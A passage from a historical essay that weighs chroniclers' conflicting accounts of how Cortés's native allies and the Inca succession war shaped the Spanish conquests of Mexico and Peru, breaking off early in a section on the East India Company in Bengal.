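Historians dispute even the size of the Spanish force. Matthew Restall put the number who left Cuba with Cortés at 450. Grunberg (2022), in a hostile review of *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, the Spanish edition of Restall's book, corrected this to almost 600. He also put the total number who had taken part by 1521 at about 2,100, against Restall's 3,000. A minimum comes from a 1519 petition with the signatures or marks of 346 members of the expedition, including 80 previously unknown to historians, as Huber notes in Huber and Schwaller's *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (2025).

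Figures for native armies are much less reliable. Cortés marched inland in August 1519 with 315 Spaniards and several hundred Totonacs. He fought the Otomi who guarded Tlaxcala's northern frontier, and then the main Tlaxcalan army. Cortés told his king that 149,000 men attacked his camp in one assault. Díaz, who was also there, put the number at about 50,000. Grunberg advises treating all such figures as rough estimates, since sixteenth-century writers did not share the modern concern for exactness.

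Cortés could not safely turn back. According to HistoryNet, a retreat would have alienated the Totonacs and invited Aztec retaliation, and he probably faced execution for disobeying the governor of Cuba. After about two weeks the Tlaxcalans made peace and joined him. Old hatred of Tenochtitlan cannot have been enough to win them over, because they first tried to kill Cortés, its potential enemy. They changed their minds when they found that they couldn't do so without heavy losses. But they committed themselves before the Spaniards had won anything against the Aztecs, so they were not simply backing the winner.

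Tlaxcala's rulers also offered the Spaniards their daughters in marriage to seal the alliance, according to University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*. Aztec rulers had long used marriages to tie other ruling families to their own, so this form of guarantee was familiar in the region, though the Spaniards may not have understood it that way.

Cortés wrote that 100,000 Tlaxcalans set out with him for Cholula, a nearby city that had recently switched its allegiance to the Aztecs, and that he sent all but five or six thousand home. The Spaniards and Tlaxcalans massacred many people in Cholula. Cortés claimed he was preventing an ambush, while Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans planned the killing to punish the city for changing sides. If Restall is right, the Tlaxcalans were already using the Spaniards to fight their own local war.

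Moctezuma then let the Spaniards into his capital. Grunberg accepts that many Mexica at first thought the Spaniards might be gods. That doesn't fit well with the behaviour of the Tlaxcalans, who shared the Mexica's language and much of their religion but had attacked the Spaniards on sight. As Kirkus Reviews summarises his argument, Restall thinks Moctezuma hoped to use the foreigners to strengthen his rule. A ruler who expected revolts would have found such a force attractive, so his subjects' disloyalty may have helped Cortés before most of them acted against him.

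In May 1520 Cortés defeated a second Spanish expedition, which the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, and added most of its men to his own force. Many of them died within weeks, when the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. Cortés reported 150 Spanish dead, while Díaz counted more than 860, including men killed over the following days. Cortés's figure is far too low, and he was writing to a king whose approval he needed.

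The weakened survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, which could have destroyed them. Mexica envoys offered Tlaxcala peace, and Xicotencatl the Younger, the general who had fought Cortés the year before, argued for accepting. The other leaders refused. Their refusal is the strongest evidence that Tlaxcala had reasons for the alliance other than expecting the Spanish to win. The debate also shows that Tlaxcala was divided about the alliance. Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged in 1521 for leaving the campaign.

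The Tlaxcalans may have demanded more for their help while the Spaniards were weak. In an inquiry that Tlaxcala's council requested in 1565, witnesses testified that Cortés had promised freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighbouring towns. An ally who understood the commitment problem would have asked for these terms. But the council was seeking favours from the crown forty-five years after the events, so it had a motive to report such promises whether or not Cortés made them.

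From August 1520 Cortés and the Tlaxcalans attacked Aztec subjects east of the Basin, and other towns began to change sides. On 31 December he entered Texcoco. Its ruler, another brother of Ixtlilxochitl, fled to Tenochtitlan, and Cortés installed a more cooperative member of the family. He now had a harbour on the lake. Spaniards designed and crewed thirteen small warships, but they depended on Tlaxcalan labour to get the timbers over the mountains to Texcoco, a task that took about 8,000 porters. The ships then cut off the canoes that brought food to the island city.

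| Stage | Spaniards | Local allies |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from Cuba, February 1519 | 450 (Restall) to almost 600 (Grunberg) | Almost none |
| March inland, August 1519 | 315 (Cortés) | At least 400 (Cortés) |
| Arrival in Tenochtitlan, November 1519 | Fewer than 450 (Díaz) | 1,000 (Díaz) to 4,000 (Cortés) |
| Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | More than 1,300 (Díaz) | More than 2,000 (Díaz) |
| Start of the siege, May 1521 | About 900 (Cortés) | 24,000 (Díaz) to more than 75,000 (Cortés) |
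| End of the siege, August 1521 | About 900 (Cortés) | More than 150,000 (Cortés) |

Modern estimates for the whole war are higher still, with Stefan Rinke writing of hundreds of thousands of allies, according to Library Journal's review of *Conquistadors and Aztecs*. By the contemporary figures, Spaniards made up between 0.5 and 4 per cent of the besieging army. Cortés put the Tlaxcalans at more than 50,000, about two-thirds of the allies he counted at the start of the siege. Although many more allies joined in 1521, most of that early force came from a people who had joined in 1519.

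Even the Tlaxcalans' loyalty was conditional. On 30 June 1521 the Mexica trapped Cortés's column on a causeway and captured dozens of Spaniards, whom they sacrificed in view of the camps. Mexica priests promised complete victory within days. Díaz wrote that nearly all the allies went home, Tlaxcalans included, and that about 200 out of 24,000 stayed. They came back when the promised victory did not come. Tlaxcala had stood by Cortés after a worse defeat the year before, but then the Spaniards were guests in its own territory and it could set terms, whereas in 1521 its warriors were far from home in enemy marshland.

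### Three rulers in eight months

The Aztecs elected each new ruler from among the dead ruler's close male relatives. A vacancy gave distant subjects a chance to rebel but rarely led to fighting within the royal family. In 1520 the system came under unusual strain. During a festival in May, Spaniards killed many unarmed nobles and warriors in the main temple precinct. Moctezuma died at the end of June. His brother Cuitlahuac, who led the expulsion of the Spaniards, ruled for about eighty days before smallpox killed him. Cuauhtemoc succeeded him around the beginning of 1521. Nahua annals report that the Mexica killed several of Moctezuma's sons in these months.

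Historians still dispute how Moctezuma died. In most Spanish accounts he died from stones thrown by his own people, but in several native accounts the Spaniards murdered him, as Restall also believes. Grunberg argues that they did not murder him, because their captive was their only possible way out of the city. He prefers Díaz's report that Moctezuma, already injured, let himself die. The dispute matters little for the claim about division, since in all these accounts he died because the Spaniards were there.

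The crisis of 1520 is therefore not evidence that the empire was already divided. But its subjects had a record of rebelling whenever the throne was empty, and in 1520 it was empty twice. Chalco and Texcoco changed sides within weeks of Cuitlahuac's death. Cortés could not have planned the smallpox, and it would have helped him less if the provinces had not tended to rebel between rulers.

### What the writers wanted

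Cortés's letters are the earliest detailed account, and he wrote them to justify himself after disobeying his governor. He claimed that Moctezuma had accepted the Spanish king as his lord, which allowed him to present the uprising of 1520 as treason and his attack as a just war. In Huber and Schwaller's volume, Miguel Pastrana Flores argues that such a surrender made no sense in Nahua political thought.

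Cortés gave larger figures for his indigenous allies than Díaz did, so the numbers do not support the common claim that the Spaniards concealed their allies. Perhaps he found it flattering to have commanded 150,000 men, but he played down the allies' own aims. Díaz, an old soldier who thought others had given Cortés too much credit, wanted recognition for the ordinary Spaniards and had less to gain from reporting large numbers of Tlaxcalans.

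The fullest native account of the conquest is the last book of the Florentine Codex, which the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua scholars between the 1550s and 1570s. Many of his informants came from Tlatelolco, Tenochtitlan's twin city and former rival. They praised Tlatelolco's warriors and portrayed Moctezuma as feeble. Their testimony is valuable on the siege but is poor evidence of what Moctezuma was thinking.

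Tlaxcala's nobles wanted privileges from the Spanish crown, so they presented themselves as loyal from the start. The Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a painted cloth from the middle of the century, omits the fighting of September 1519, as do the drawings in a history that Diego Muñoz Camargo took to Philip II. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo compared these with the Huamantla Map, which Otomi painters made in the same region. The map shows people bringing the Spaniards gifts, but also bearded horsemen cutting off native heads. The accounts probably differ because the Otomi bore the first attack, while the Tlaxcalan nobility collected most of the rewards.

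Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a descendant of Ixtlilxochitl, the rebel prince of Texcoco, wrote his history in the early seventeenth century. Part of it is published in English as *The Native Conquistador*. It is a good corrective to Cortés and Díaz, but he was also promoting his family. He wrote that the prince mustered 200,000 warriors, while Cortés credited Texcoco with about 50,000. He is also the main source for the dispute of 1515. A split in the kingdom is plausible because rival brothers did end up on opposite sides in 1521, but how much of it the prince controlled in 1519 is unknown.

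In 1560 the council of Huexotzinco, Tlaxcala's neighbour, wrote to the king that its people had welcomed the Spaniards freely, and compared its record favourably with Tlaxcala's. In *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*, Robert Haskett traces the case of Don Zacarías de Santiago, a Tlaxcalan noble who visited Philip II in 1584 and came home with a coat of arms. By the eighteenth century, villagers defending their land held papers with an impossible account of him greeting Cortés in 1519.

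These petitioners all had a reason to claim that they had joined earlier and more willingly than they did, so a count of willing early allies based on their petitions will be too high. Cortés had no such motive, and he wrote his letters within months or a couple of years of the events. The letters are therefore a safer source for the order in which peoples joined, though they are useless for estimating the size of a Tlaxcalan army.

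### Whose war it was

For a long time historians neglected the Spaniards' native allies. *Indian conquistadors* (Matthew and Oudijk, 2007) aims to correct this. StrategyPage's review of the book explains that neither Spanish scholars defending Madrid's right to rule nor post-colonial critics of Spain had wanted to give native forces much of a part. Mexicans had long remembered the Tlaxcalans, but often as traitors, which assumes that they owed loyalty to Tenochtitlan.

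Hassig (1994), in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, argued that native rulers allied with Cortés to pursue their own goals, and that Indians defeated other Indians while the Spaniards exploited the result. Restall goes further. HistoryNet's review of his book reports that he considers Cortés a mediocre captain who survived a civil war that was partly of his own making. Grunberg replies that Cortés quickly recognised the latent rebellion in the empire, built a policy of alliances on it and placed himself above all the allies as the king's representative. Restall describes the war as a contest between two native triple alliances, led by Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan, but Grunberg says that no source does so. Grunberg also suspects that Restall reduced Tenochtitlan's population to 60,000 to make the two sides look more equal. Smith and Berdan thought it was 150,000 to 200,000.

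Camilla Townsend, who works from histories that Nahuas wrote in their own language, puts more weight on technology. In *Fifth Sun* (2019) she argued that people in Mexico soon understood what steel, horses and ships could do, and that Spaniards would keep coming. Joining them was therefore reasonable for a people that wanted to be on the winning side. This explains Tlaxcala's behaviour in September 1519 better than resentment alone does. It also means the alliances were partly a result of Spanish strength, so they cannot be treated simply as a rival explanation for the conquest.

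The best argument against calling this a native war that Spaniards joined is that Tlaxcala had fought the Triple Alliance for decades without coming close to taking Tenochtitlan, yet was helping to demolish the city within two years of Cortés's arrival. The Spaniards added ships, horses, steel and a commander whom peoples with old quarrels would all follow, and smallpox came with them. But without native allies, about 900 Spaniards could not have surrounded an island city of that size, fed themselves and kept the causeways open. Hassig's formula describes the fighting accurately but doesn't adequately explain why the city fell in 1521 and not in 1501.

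Resentment also doesn't explain what the allies did next. Nahuas, Zapotecs and Mixtecs fought beside Spaniards in Central America, against peoples who had never ruled them. Tenochtitlan had already fallen, so hatred of it can't have been the motive. They were behaving like conquerors, as the Aztecs' own subjects had when they joined imperial campaigns for loot and rewards. *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew 2012) follows one group of the native conquistadors who fought in Central America, and their descendants, at Ciudad Vieja in Guatemala through the whole colonial period.

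The debate over what to call the war is partly about blame. Huber objects to Restall's term "Spanish-Aztec War" because it leaves out the Tlaxcalans and the three centuries of colonial rule that followed. But he also warns that the more credit historians give the allies for the victory, the easier it becomes to hold them responsible for the colony.

The allies did not expect a colony of that kind. Carballo argues that they knew a system in which the strongest city took tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone, while Spain was building an empire it would control directly. Tlaxcala kept a degree of self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, but Huexotzinco, which had fought for Cortés in 1521, was in court ten years later against representatives of the colonial government. Its people's evidence, the *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531*, is eight sheets of native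 paper with painted records of the goods and services they had given as tribute.

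## Peru, 1532–1572: chronicles of the succession war and allies' lawsuits

The Mexican throne fell vacant twice in 1520, both times after the Spaniards had arrived, but in Peru two half-brothers had already fought a war over the throne when Pizarro marched inland in 1532. Pizarro's men had done nothing to start that war, though other Europeans may have caused it unknowingly if the disease that killed the brothers' father came from the Caribbean.

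### How the Incas chose a ruler

The Sapa Inca, or sole ruler, had many wives and sons. The first Spanish writers assumed that the eldest legitimate son inherited, as in Castile, unless he was unfit to rule. Historians have moved away from this view since the 1950s, as Hernández Astete (2012) describes in *La sucesión entre los incas*. María Rostworowski, who led the change, argued that the throne went to the most capable candidate, with some preference for sons of the principal wife. A ruler could make a son co-ruler to train and test him, but could also change his mind.

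A candidate for the throne needed support from the panacas, the royal kin groups that each looked after the mummy and estates of a dead ruler. His mother mattered a great deal because her relatives controlled people and could call up labour for him, and a well-chosen wife brought him a second set of allies. The Andean chronicler Pachacuti Yamqui wrote that Huayna Capac, the father of Huascar and Atahualpa, wanted to marry his sister Mama Coca. She refused, so he took offerings to their father's mummy and asked for her, but the mummy never answered. Hernández Astete takes the silence as a refusal by her lineage, which may have wanted an alliance with someone else.

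Rivalry was therefore normal. The historian Franklin Pease noticed that every succession in Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa's chronicle had two candidates, and that the old ruler's choice never took power. The conflict after the death of Topa Inca, Huayna Capac's father, lasted two years. According to Nair's *Competing Wives and Favored Sons* (2016), it led to the punishment of a royal lineage, the banishment of an heir apparent and the execution of one of Topa Inca's wives.

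Even so, an invader could not count on finding the throne in dispute. Topa Inca died in about 1493, 39 years before Cajamarca. If the later war lasted three to five years, rivals contested the throne in five to seven of those 39 years. An invader who arrived in a random year would have had a 13 to 18 per cent chance of finding such a dispute, and a smaller chance of finding a full-scale war. The dates are rough, but they suggest that Pizarro was lucky to arrive when he did.

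In *Cultural Materialism, Split Inheritance, and the Expansion of Ancient Peruvian Empires* (1981), Geoffrey Conrad proposed that split inheritance explained the growth of the Inca empire, as he found explanations based on material needs unconvincing. Under this custom, a new ruler inherited the office, but his predecessor's panaca kept the property, so each ruler had to acquire his own. Conrad and Arthur Demarest developed the thesis in a 1984 book. The archaeologist Kevin Lane still accepted the custom in a 2022 book quoted in michaelgheller's *Inca Political Power*.

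The custom is more plausible than its supposed effect. Most royal estates lay in the valleys around Cuzco, so a ruler who needed land for his household would have gained little from wars in Ecuador. But the panacas' wealth did cause trouble. Pedro Pizarro, a young relative of the commander, wrote that Huascar turned the nobles against him by threatening to bury the royal mummies and take all the mummies' property.

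### What killed Huayna Capac

Huayna Capac died in the north of the empire after years of campaigning there, and his chosen heir, Ninan Cuyochi, died at about the same time. The date of Huayna Capac's death is uncertain. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* puts it in the spring of 1528, after the governor of the port of Tumbes had sent him news of strangers on the coast. Many historians prefer 1527, and the Interamerican Institute quotes an estimate of 1525 or slightly earlier for the epidemic. *Ao germe o que é do germe* (Martínez Castilla, 2020) quotes the Andean writer Guaman Poma, who claimed that the dying ruler had ordered his people to keep his death secret. If he did, that would help to explain why the date is uncertain.

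The case for smallpox rests on the chroniclers. The historian José Toribio Polo wrote that Cieza, Herrera, Pizarro, Sarmiento and Cobo affirmed it. But in the passage Polo quoted, Sarmiento wrote that Huayna Capac fell ill with fevers, and that others called it smallpox or measles. Guaman Poma named both measles and smallpox. None of these men saw the illness, and all wrote after smallpox had become familiar in the Americas.

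*Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2004) calls the evidence for any smallpox epidemic in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". It contrasts Peru with Mexico, where many kinds of source describe the first outbreak. In Peru the case for an early epidemic depends on brief remarks in chronicles, and few chroniclers stated plainly that Huayna Capac died of smallpox.

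The Interamerican Institute proposes bartonellosis, an Andean bacterial disease spread by sand flies. It causes fever and a severe rash, and it has broken out among marching armies and workers on large building projects, so it could explain Huayna Capac's death on campaign. It is a weaker explanation for the deaths that Sarmiento reported among his relatives in Cuzco, because the city is at 3,400 metres and the flies live mostly in warmer valleys.

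Geneticists tested 13 people from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile and found the smallpox virus itself in two, a woman in her early thirties and a younger man. They published their results in *Science* on 30 July 2026, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Smallpox DNA Hidden for Centuries in Mummies Found in Chile* reports. Archaeology Magazine's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came From Europe* (2026) dates the two to between 1492 and 1631. They could have died a century after Huayna Capac and more than 2,000 kilometres from him, so their infections are not evidence of what made him ill. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, which includes comments from several specialists, still calls the evidence on his death inconclusive.

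The cause of Huayna Capac's death affects what the Inca case can prove. If he died of smallpox, Spanish settlement in the Caribbean and Panama had indirectly caused the war that Pizarro exploited, and the empire was already divided only in the sense that the division came before the soldiers. If he died of a local disease, the division had nothing to do with Europeans, and Pizarro was lucky to arrive when he did.

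### The war between the brothers

Huascar took the throne in Cuzco, while Atahualpa stayed in the north with the veterans of his father's campaigns. *The Inca Civil War Rediscovered* (Kyorlenski, 2023), the fullest recent reconstruction of what followed, compares the chroniclers battle by battle and argues that Huascar wasted a strong position. Huascar fell out with the nobility, his mother tried to prevent his marriage to his sister, and according to the friar Martín de Murúa, his wife secretly begged Atahualpa to intervene.

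Atahualpa first asked to govern the northern frontier. Murúa thought the request sincere and Huascar the aggressor, while Cieza and Pedro Pizarro thought Atahualpa was using it to hide his preparations for revolt. Pachacuti Yamqui blamed Urco Colla, lord of the Cañari in southern Ecuador, for telling Huascar that his brother wanted to be Inca of the north. Huascar also had a practical reason to fight, because an Inca ruler was supposed to conquer new lands and Atahualpa controlled the frontier where conquest was still possible.

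Huascar's general Atoco marched north with a small, fast army, and the Cañari joined him. They captured Atahualpa, but he broke through the wall of his prison with a metal bar that a woman had brought him. At Ambato, Atahualpa's general Chalcuchima attacked from a hillside with 5,000 men and captured Atoco. Sarmiento saw the heap of bones there more than forty years later. More battles followed around Tomebamba, the main Inca city of the north, which Atahualpa's army eventually burned.

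The fighting may then have paused for a long time. Only Murúa and Pachacuti Yamqui mention this pause, which Murúa says lasted three years. Kyorlenski finds it credible because the known battles don't fill the time between Huayna Capac's death and Pizarro's arrival. If he is right, the empire spent much of this period at an armed standstill, and the most destructive fighting came near the end.

When the war resumed, Atahualpa's generals Quizquiz and Chalcuchima won again at Tomebamba and this time pursued Huascar's forces south through the Andes, defeating one new army after another. In about April 1532 they captured Huascar near Cuzco. Their soldiers had years of experience, while his were mostly conscripts.

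The provinces kept supplying those conscripts. Chroniclers mention some revolts on the northern coast and frontier, but Kyorlenski concludes that Huascar retained the support of almost the whole empire. His army at Jauja, in the central highlands, included Huancas, Chancas and at least half a dozen other peoples. Ten thousand Chachapoya, from the north-eastern forests, joined his general at Cajamarca, and only 3,000 survived to go home. Subjects who hated Inca rule had an excellent chance to break away from the empire in these years, but most of them fought for one of the rival Incas instead.

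The details of the war are much less secure than its outcome.

| Writer | Date | Connection | Battles reported in the north | Won by Huascar's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerez | 1534 | Pizarro's secretary | 1 | 0 |
| Cieza | c. 1550 | Soldier who interviewed Incas in Cuzco | 3 | 1 |
| Betanzos | 1550s | Interpreter, married to Atahualpa's widow | 3 | 0 |
| Sarmiento | 1572 | Historian for the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo | 2 | 0 |
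| Pachacuti Yamqui | c. 1613 | Andean noble | 7 | 1 |
| Murúa | 1616 | Friar | 8 | 2 |
| Garcilaso | 1617 | Son of a Spaniard and a Cuzco noblewoman | 0 | 0 |

The earliest account, López de Xerez's *Verdadera relación de la conquista del Perú*, records a single northern battle, while the two longest lists of battles come from men who wrote eighty years after the war. These later writers may have had better informants, or the story may have grown. Cieza admitted that he had heard so many versions that he followed the most common one.

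The chroniclers' family and political loyalties also matter. Betanzos spoke Quechua and heard the story from his wife's relatives, which makes him valuable on Inca politics, but he has Atahualpa winning every battle in the north. Garcilaso, whose mother belonged to the Cuzco nobility that Atahualpa's generals had massacred, portrayed Atahualpa as a bastard and a tyrant. Sarmiento wrote for a viceroy who wanted to show that the Incas had never been lawful rulers. Calling Atahualpa a usurper suited the Spaniards, who had killed him, but the word presupposes a rule of inheritance that the Incas probably did not have.

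### Pizarro's calendar

Pizarro made two earlier voyages down the Pacific coast.

| Date | The Inca empire | Pizarro |
|---|---|---|
| 1524–1525 | Huayna Capac is probably still alive | First voyage, which turns back on the coast of Colombia |
| 1526–1528 | Huayna Capac and his heir die | Second voyage, which reaches Tumbes |
| 1529 | The war has begun or is about to | Obtains a royal licence in Spain to conquer Peru |
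| 1531 | The brothers are fighting or preparing to | Lands in Ecuador on his third voyage |
| April 1532 | Atahualpa's generals capture Huascar | Still on the northern coast |
| November 1532 | Atahualpa is at Cajamarca and his generals are in the south | Captures Atahualpa |

On his second voyage, Pizarro reached Tumbes with one ship and a handful of companions. He had come to explore, and he admired the city and went home. His failure to conquer anything in 1528 is therefore no evidence that the Incas were then too united to conquer. The voyage did warn them, but whoever ruled in the next four years was too busy with a civil war, or with preparing for one, to do much about the reports of bearded men on the coast.

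By 1532 the war had drawn Atahualpa's best generals far to the south. Quizquiz was holding Cuzco, more than 1,000 kilometres from Cajamarca. But Atahualpa still had tens of thousands of men with him, so the generals' absence did not decide the outcome of the ambush. Had they been at Cajamarca, they might have advised him better or attacked the Spaniards in the following days.

Atahualpa's confidence is easier to connect with the war. He had just beaten every army that Huascar sent, and 168 foreigners could hardly have seemed as dangerous. But the war may not explain his confidence, since Moctezuma let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan without having fought a brother for his throne.

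The writers agree that the meeting went wrong when Atahualpa threw down a religious book that the friar Vicente de Valverde had given him. Titu Cusi Yupanqui, a nephew of Atahualpa who later ruled at Vilcabamba, claimed in his *Instrucción a don Lope García de Castro* (1570), addressed to the former Spanish governor, that the Spaniards had also poured away a drink Atahualpa had offered them earlier. Spanish writers had reason to present the attack as punishment for sacrilege, and Titu Cusi to present it as the last in a series of insults. Neither the book nor the drink can have caused the ambush, because the horsemen were already in hiding.

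The next eight months show how useful a captured ruler was. In March 1533 Pizarro's brother Hernando rode with a small party to Hatun Xauxa, the Inca centre at Jauja, where Chalcuchima commanded a large army. Perales Munguía (2016) retells the eyewitness reports in *Periplos europeos tempranos y fiestas andinas*. The visitors expected an attack. Instead, one of Huayna Capac's sons persuaded Chalcuchima to meet them, and a few days later he left with them for Cajamarca, where he too became a prisoner. Division cannot explain why an experienced general with a large army gave himself up while his lord was a hostage. His surrender fits John Elliott's view that the empire was vulnerable because so much depended on one man.

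Division became decisive after the Spaniards executed Atahualpa and had to march to Cuzco. With no hostage left to protect, some of his soldiers fought hard. Pedro Sancho, who had replaced Xerez as secretary, reported that near Cuzco Manco, a son of Huayna Capac, offered Pizarro all the help he could give to drive the men of Quito out of the country. In the passage quoted in *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003), Manco calls them enemies and foreigners. He had survived the massacre of Huascar's relatives, and only the Spaniards had beaten the army responsible. Pizarro entered Cuzco as an ally of the side that had lost the succession war.

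### Old grievances and new ones

Bravo Guerreira attributes the help Pizarro received to traditional hostility between the Incas and the peoples on the edges of their empire. Her own evidence often points to a more recent cause, the war of succession between Huascar and Atahualpa. When the Spaniards reached Jauja in October 1533, Sancho wrote, the inhabitants celebrated because they expected to escape from slavery under "that foreign people", meaning Atahualpa's army from Quito, which had been occupying the town. Sancho also reported that townspeople pointed out soldiers from Quito who were hiding, so that the Spaniards would kill them. These people had fought for Huascar and lost, and they wanted revenge on the winners.

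The Cañari had both kinds of grievance. Topa Inca had conquered them despite determined resistance, and Huayna Capac had moved some of them to Cuzco. But they became firm allies of Spain because of massacres during the succession war, when Atahualpa punished them for supporting his brother. As the Spaniards approached Cuzco, a Cañari named Chilche came out to meet Pizarro and promised to serve the Christians until he died. About fifty Cañari and Chachapoya joined the Spaniards in the city. In Ecuador, the Cañari asked another Spanish captain, Sebastián de Benalcázar, to protect them from one of Atahualpa's surviving generals, and then guided Benalcázar to Quito.

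Spanish officials exempted the colony of Cañari and Chachapoya in Cuzco from tribute as a reward. In about 1571 one official described these men as great enemies of the Incas who guarded the chief magistrate and patrolled the city with him at night. Their privileges gave them a reason to stay loyal, whatever had first brought them to the Spanish side.

The Spaniards' main ally among the Chachapoya was a lord named Guaman. He was Atahualpa's prisoner at Cajamarca when Pizarro captured Atahualpa, and Pizarro assigned Guaman and his people to serve the Spanish soldiers. Guaman later went home and welcomed the captain Alonso de Alvarado, who first arrived with only thirteen men. Cieza wrote that 3,000 local warriors then helped Alvarado subdue their neighbours to the east. Like the Tlaxcalans, the Chachapoya were using the Spaniards in a local war.

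Some offers came to nothing. The lord of Tarama, north of Jauja, sent two envoys to promise the Spaniards 300 warriors. The captain Hernando de Soto suspected a trick, tortured the men and sent them back mutilated. Bravo Guerreira thinks this explains why people around Tarama turned against the Spaniards. The order of events makes this unlikely, because Soto received the envoys on the last stretch before Cuzco, when the army had already passed Tarama and met hostile crowds there. According to Cieza, those crowds wanted to avenge Atahualpa. They also killed a son of Huayna Capac who was scouting for Pizarro, and called him a traitor. Atahualpa still had supporters in the central highlands, so the country was not divided simply between the Incas and the people they had oppressed.

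The best-documented allies were the Huanca of the Jauja valley. In the 1550s and 1560s their lords went to the royal court in Lima to claim rewards for what they had given to Spanish armies since 1533. They took their figures from khipus, the knotted cords on which Andean officials kept accounts. The keepers listed the food, cloth, llamas, porters and servants provided in each delivery, and recorded what soldiers had stolen separately.

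The Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published these claims in 1971 and based a broad argument on them. As Perales Munguía summarises it, the Huanca had been a proud kingdom before the Incas defeated them, and they hated their conquerors. When they heard of Atahualpa's capture, they sent Pizarro gifts and offered an alliance, then stayed loyal until 1554. On this account, the Incas fell largely because their subjects wanted to be free.

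Claims of this kind are good evidence of what the lords supplied but poor evidence of why they supplied it. Archaeologists have counted 1,069 Inca storehouses on the slopes above Hatun Xauxa, so the valley could feed an army, and an accountant had little reason to invent daily deliveries of maize. But José Carlos de la Puente pointed out that the lords were petitioning for rewards while Spaniards were arguing about whether settlers should keep their grants of native labour permanently. A lord who had fed whichever army held the valley would naturally describe this as loyalty when he petitioned twenty-five years later.

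Perales Munguía also disputes Espinoza's view that the Huanca held a brilliant feast in honour of Hernando Pizarro in March 1533. The Spaniards reported as many as 100,000 people dancing and drinking in the square, which is surely too many. Hatun Xauxa was an Inca ceremonial centre and March was a season of important rites, so the crowd had probably gathered for its own festival. Even the gifts may have meant less than an alliance, since Pease argued that Andean people normally opened relations with any powerful person by giving goods and labour.

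The Huanca certainly supplied and served the Spaniards. An old hatred of the Incas is a doubtful motive, since the Huanca had fought in Huascar's army the year before.

### The rising of 1536

Manco had asked for help against the men of Quito. By 1535 the Spaniards had beaten them, and he had nothing left to offer that the Spaniards could not take. Pizarro had recognised him as Inca, but nobody could make the conquerors treat him as one. This is the commitment problem that James Fearon described, except that Manco was slow to see it. Manco's son Titu Cusi described how Pizarro's brothers imprisoned Manco, demanded gold and took his wife. Titu Cusi was writing to win concessions from Spain and claimed, implausibly, that Manco had been the rightful heir all along, but Spanish witnesses also reported the abuse.

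In the spring of 1536 Manco slipped out of Cuzco and raised much of the country in revolt. About 190 Spaniards held the city, fewer than half of them with horses, against an army that witnesses put at 100,000 or more. The attackers burned most of Cuzco and occupied Sacsayhuaman, the fortress above it, but the Spaniards and their allies recaptured the fortress. In the mountains, Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui destroyed several columns that Pizarro had sent to relieve the city. Quizo then attacked Lima and died in the assault.

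Division alone may not explain Pizarro's success, since Manco lost even though the war between the brothers was over and he had far more men. But his rising was also less united than it looked. The Cañari of Cuzco fought for the Spaniards, as did some of Manco's own relatives. His half-brother Paullu was in Chile with Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, and stayed on the Spanish side. Witnesses later testified that warriors from Huaylas, where the mother of Pizarro's Inca companion was a powerful lady, helped save Lima.

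The Chachapoya ignored Manco's appeal. Bravo Guerreira tells the story from a petition that Juan de Alvarado, a Chachapoya interpreter, wrote in about 1553. Guaman captured the Inca noble whom Manco had sent to recruit allies, and executed him and his companions. Pizarro made Guaman lord of all the Chachapoya and gave him the Incas' herds, fields and servants in the province. Alvarado boasted that his people were the only ones who had not dared to rise against "the bearded ones". That cannot be true, because the Cañari had not risen either. Alvarado was asking for a grant of his own, so he had a reason to make Chachapoya loyalty look unique.

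Horses and terrain explain at least as much. Manco's men had learned to dig pits to trap horses, flood fields and fight from heights out of riders' reach. Quizo's army won in narrow gorges and lost on the flat ground around Lima, though its soldiers were much the same and just as united. Manco also depended on farmers, many of whom went home to plant their fields. The Spaniards could bring in men by sea, and Alonso de Alvarado marched from Chachapoyas with reinforcements. Manco gave up the siege of Cuzco in 1537, as Almagro's men returned from Chile.

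The rising is therefore an imperfect test of whether a small force needed a divided enemy to win. By then well over a thousand Spaniards were in Peru and they held the ports, while the country was not fully united. The siege does show that settling the quarrel over the throne, three years after Cajamarca, was not enough to expel the invaders.

Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of steep forested mountains north-west of Cuzco where cavalry was of little use. The Spaniards crowned Paullu in his place, so there were again two Incas. But the Spaniards spent much of the next seventeen years fighting each other and had few men to send into the forest. Spanish fugitives whom Manco had sheltered murdered him in about 1544. His successors raided the roads and negotiated. One son, Sayri Tupac, accepted an estate near Cuzco and left Vilcabamba. Another, Titu Cusi, stayed and bargained with governors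 for a decade.

The resistance at Vilcabamba came from survivors of the ruling family, as Machiavelli expected in a centralised state. Provincial lords such as Guaman, who by Machiavelli's theory should have been the next to trouble the conqueror, had benefited from the Spaniards and mostly did not resist. After Titu Cusi's death, Toledo sent an army that included Cañari warriors into Vilcabamba. It captured the last Inca, Tupac Amaru, and in September 1572 Toledo had him beheaded in the main square of Cuzco.

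## India, 1686–1818: Company records and the Mughal successor states

India offers a comparison that Mexico and Peru do not, because the East India Company attacked Bengal twice. It failed in the 1680s, when Bengal was a province of the Mughal empire, and succeeded in 1757, when Bengal had become a state of its own.

Sir Josiah Child, the London financier who ran the Company, started the first war because he wanted fortified ports where his merchants would pay no duties. In 1686 he sent ten ships and six companies of infantry to Bengal to get one. According to History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*, the expedition lost three ships on the way and had no officer above the rank of lieutenant, so merchants took command. That October the force drove Mughal troops out of Hugli, a river port, but the governor's cavalry soon forced it to leave. Fever killed most of the survivors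 on an island downstream. In 1688 the Company tried and failed to take Chittagong, farther east.

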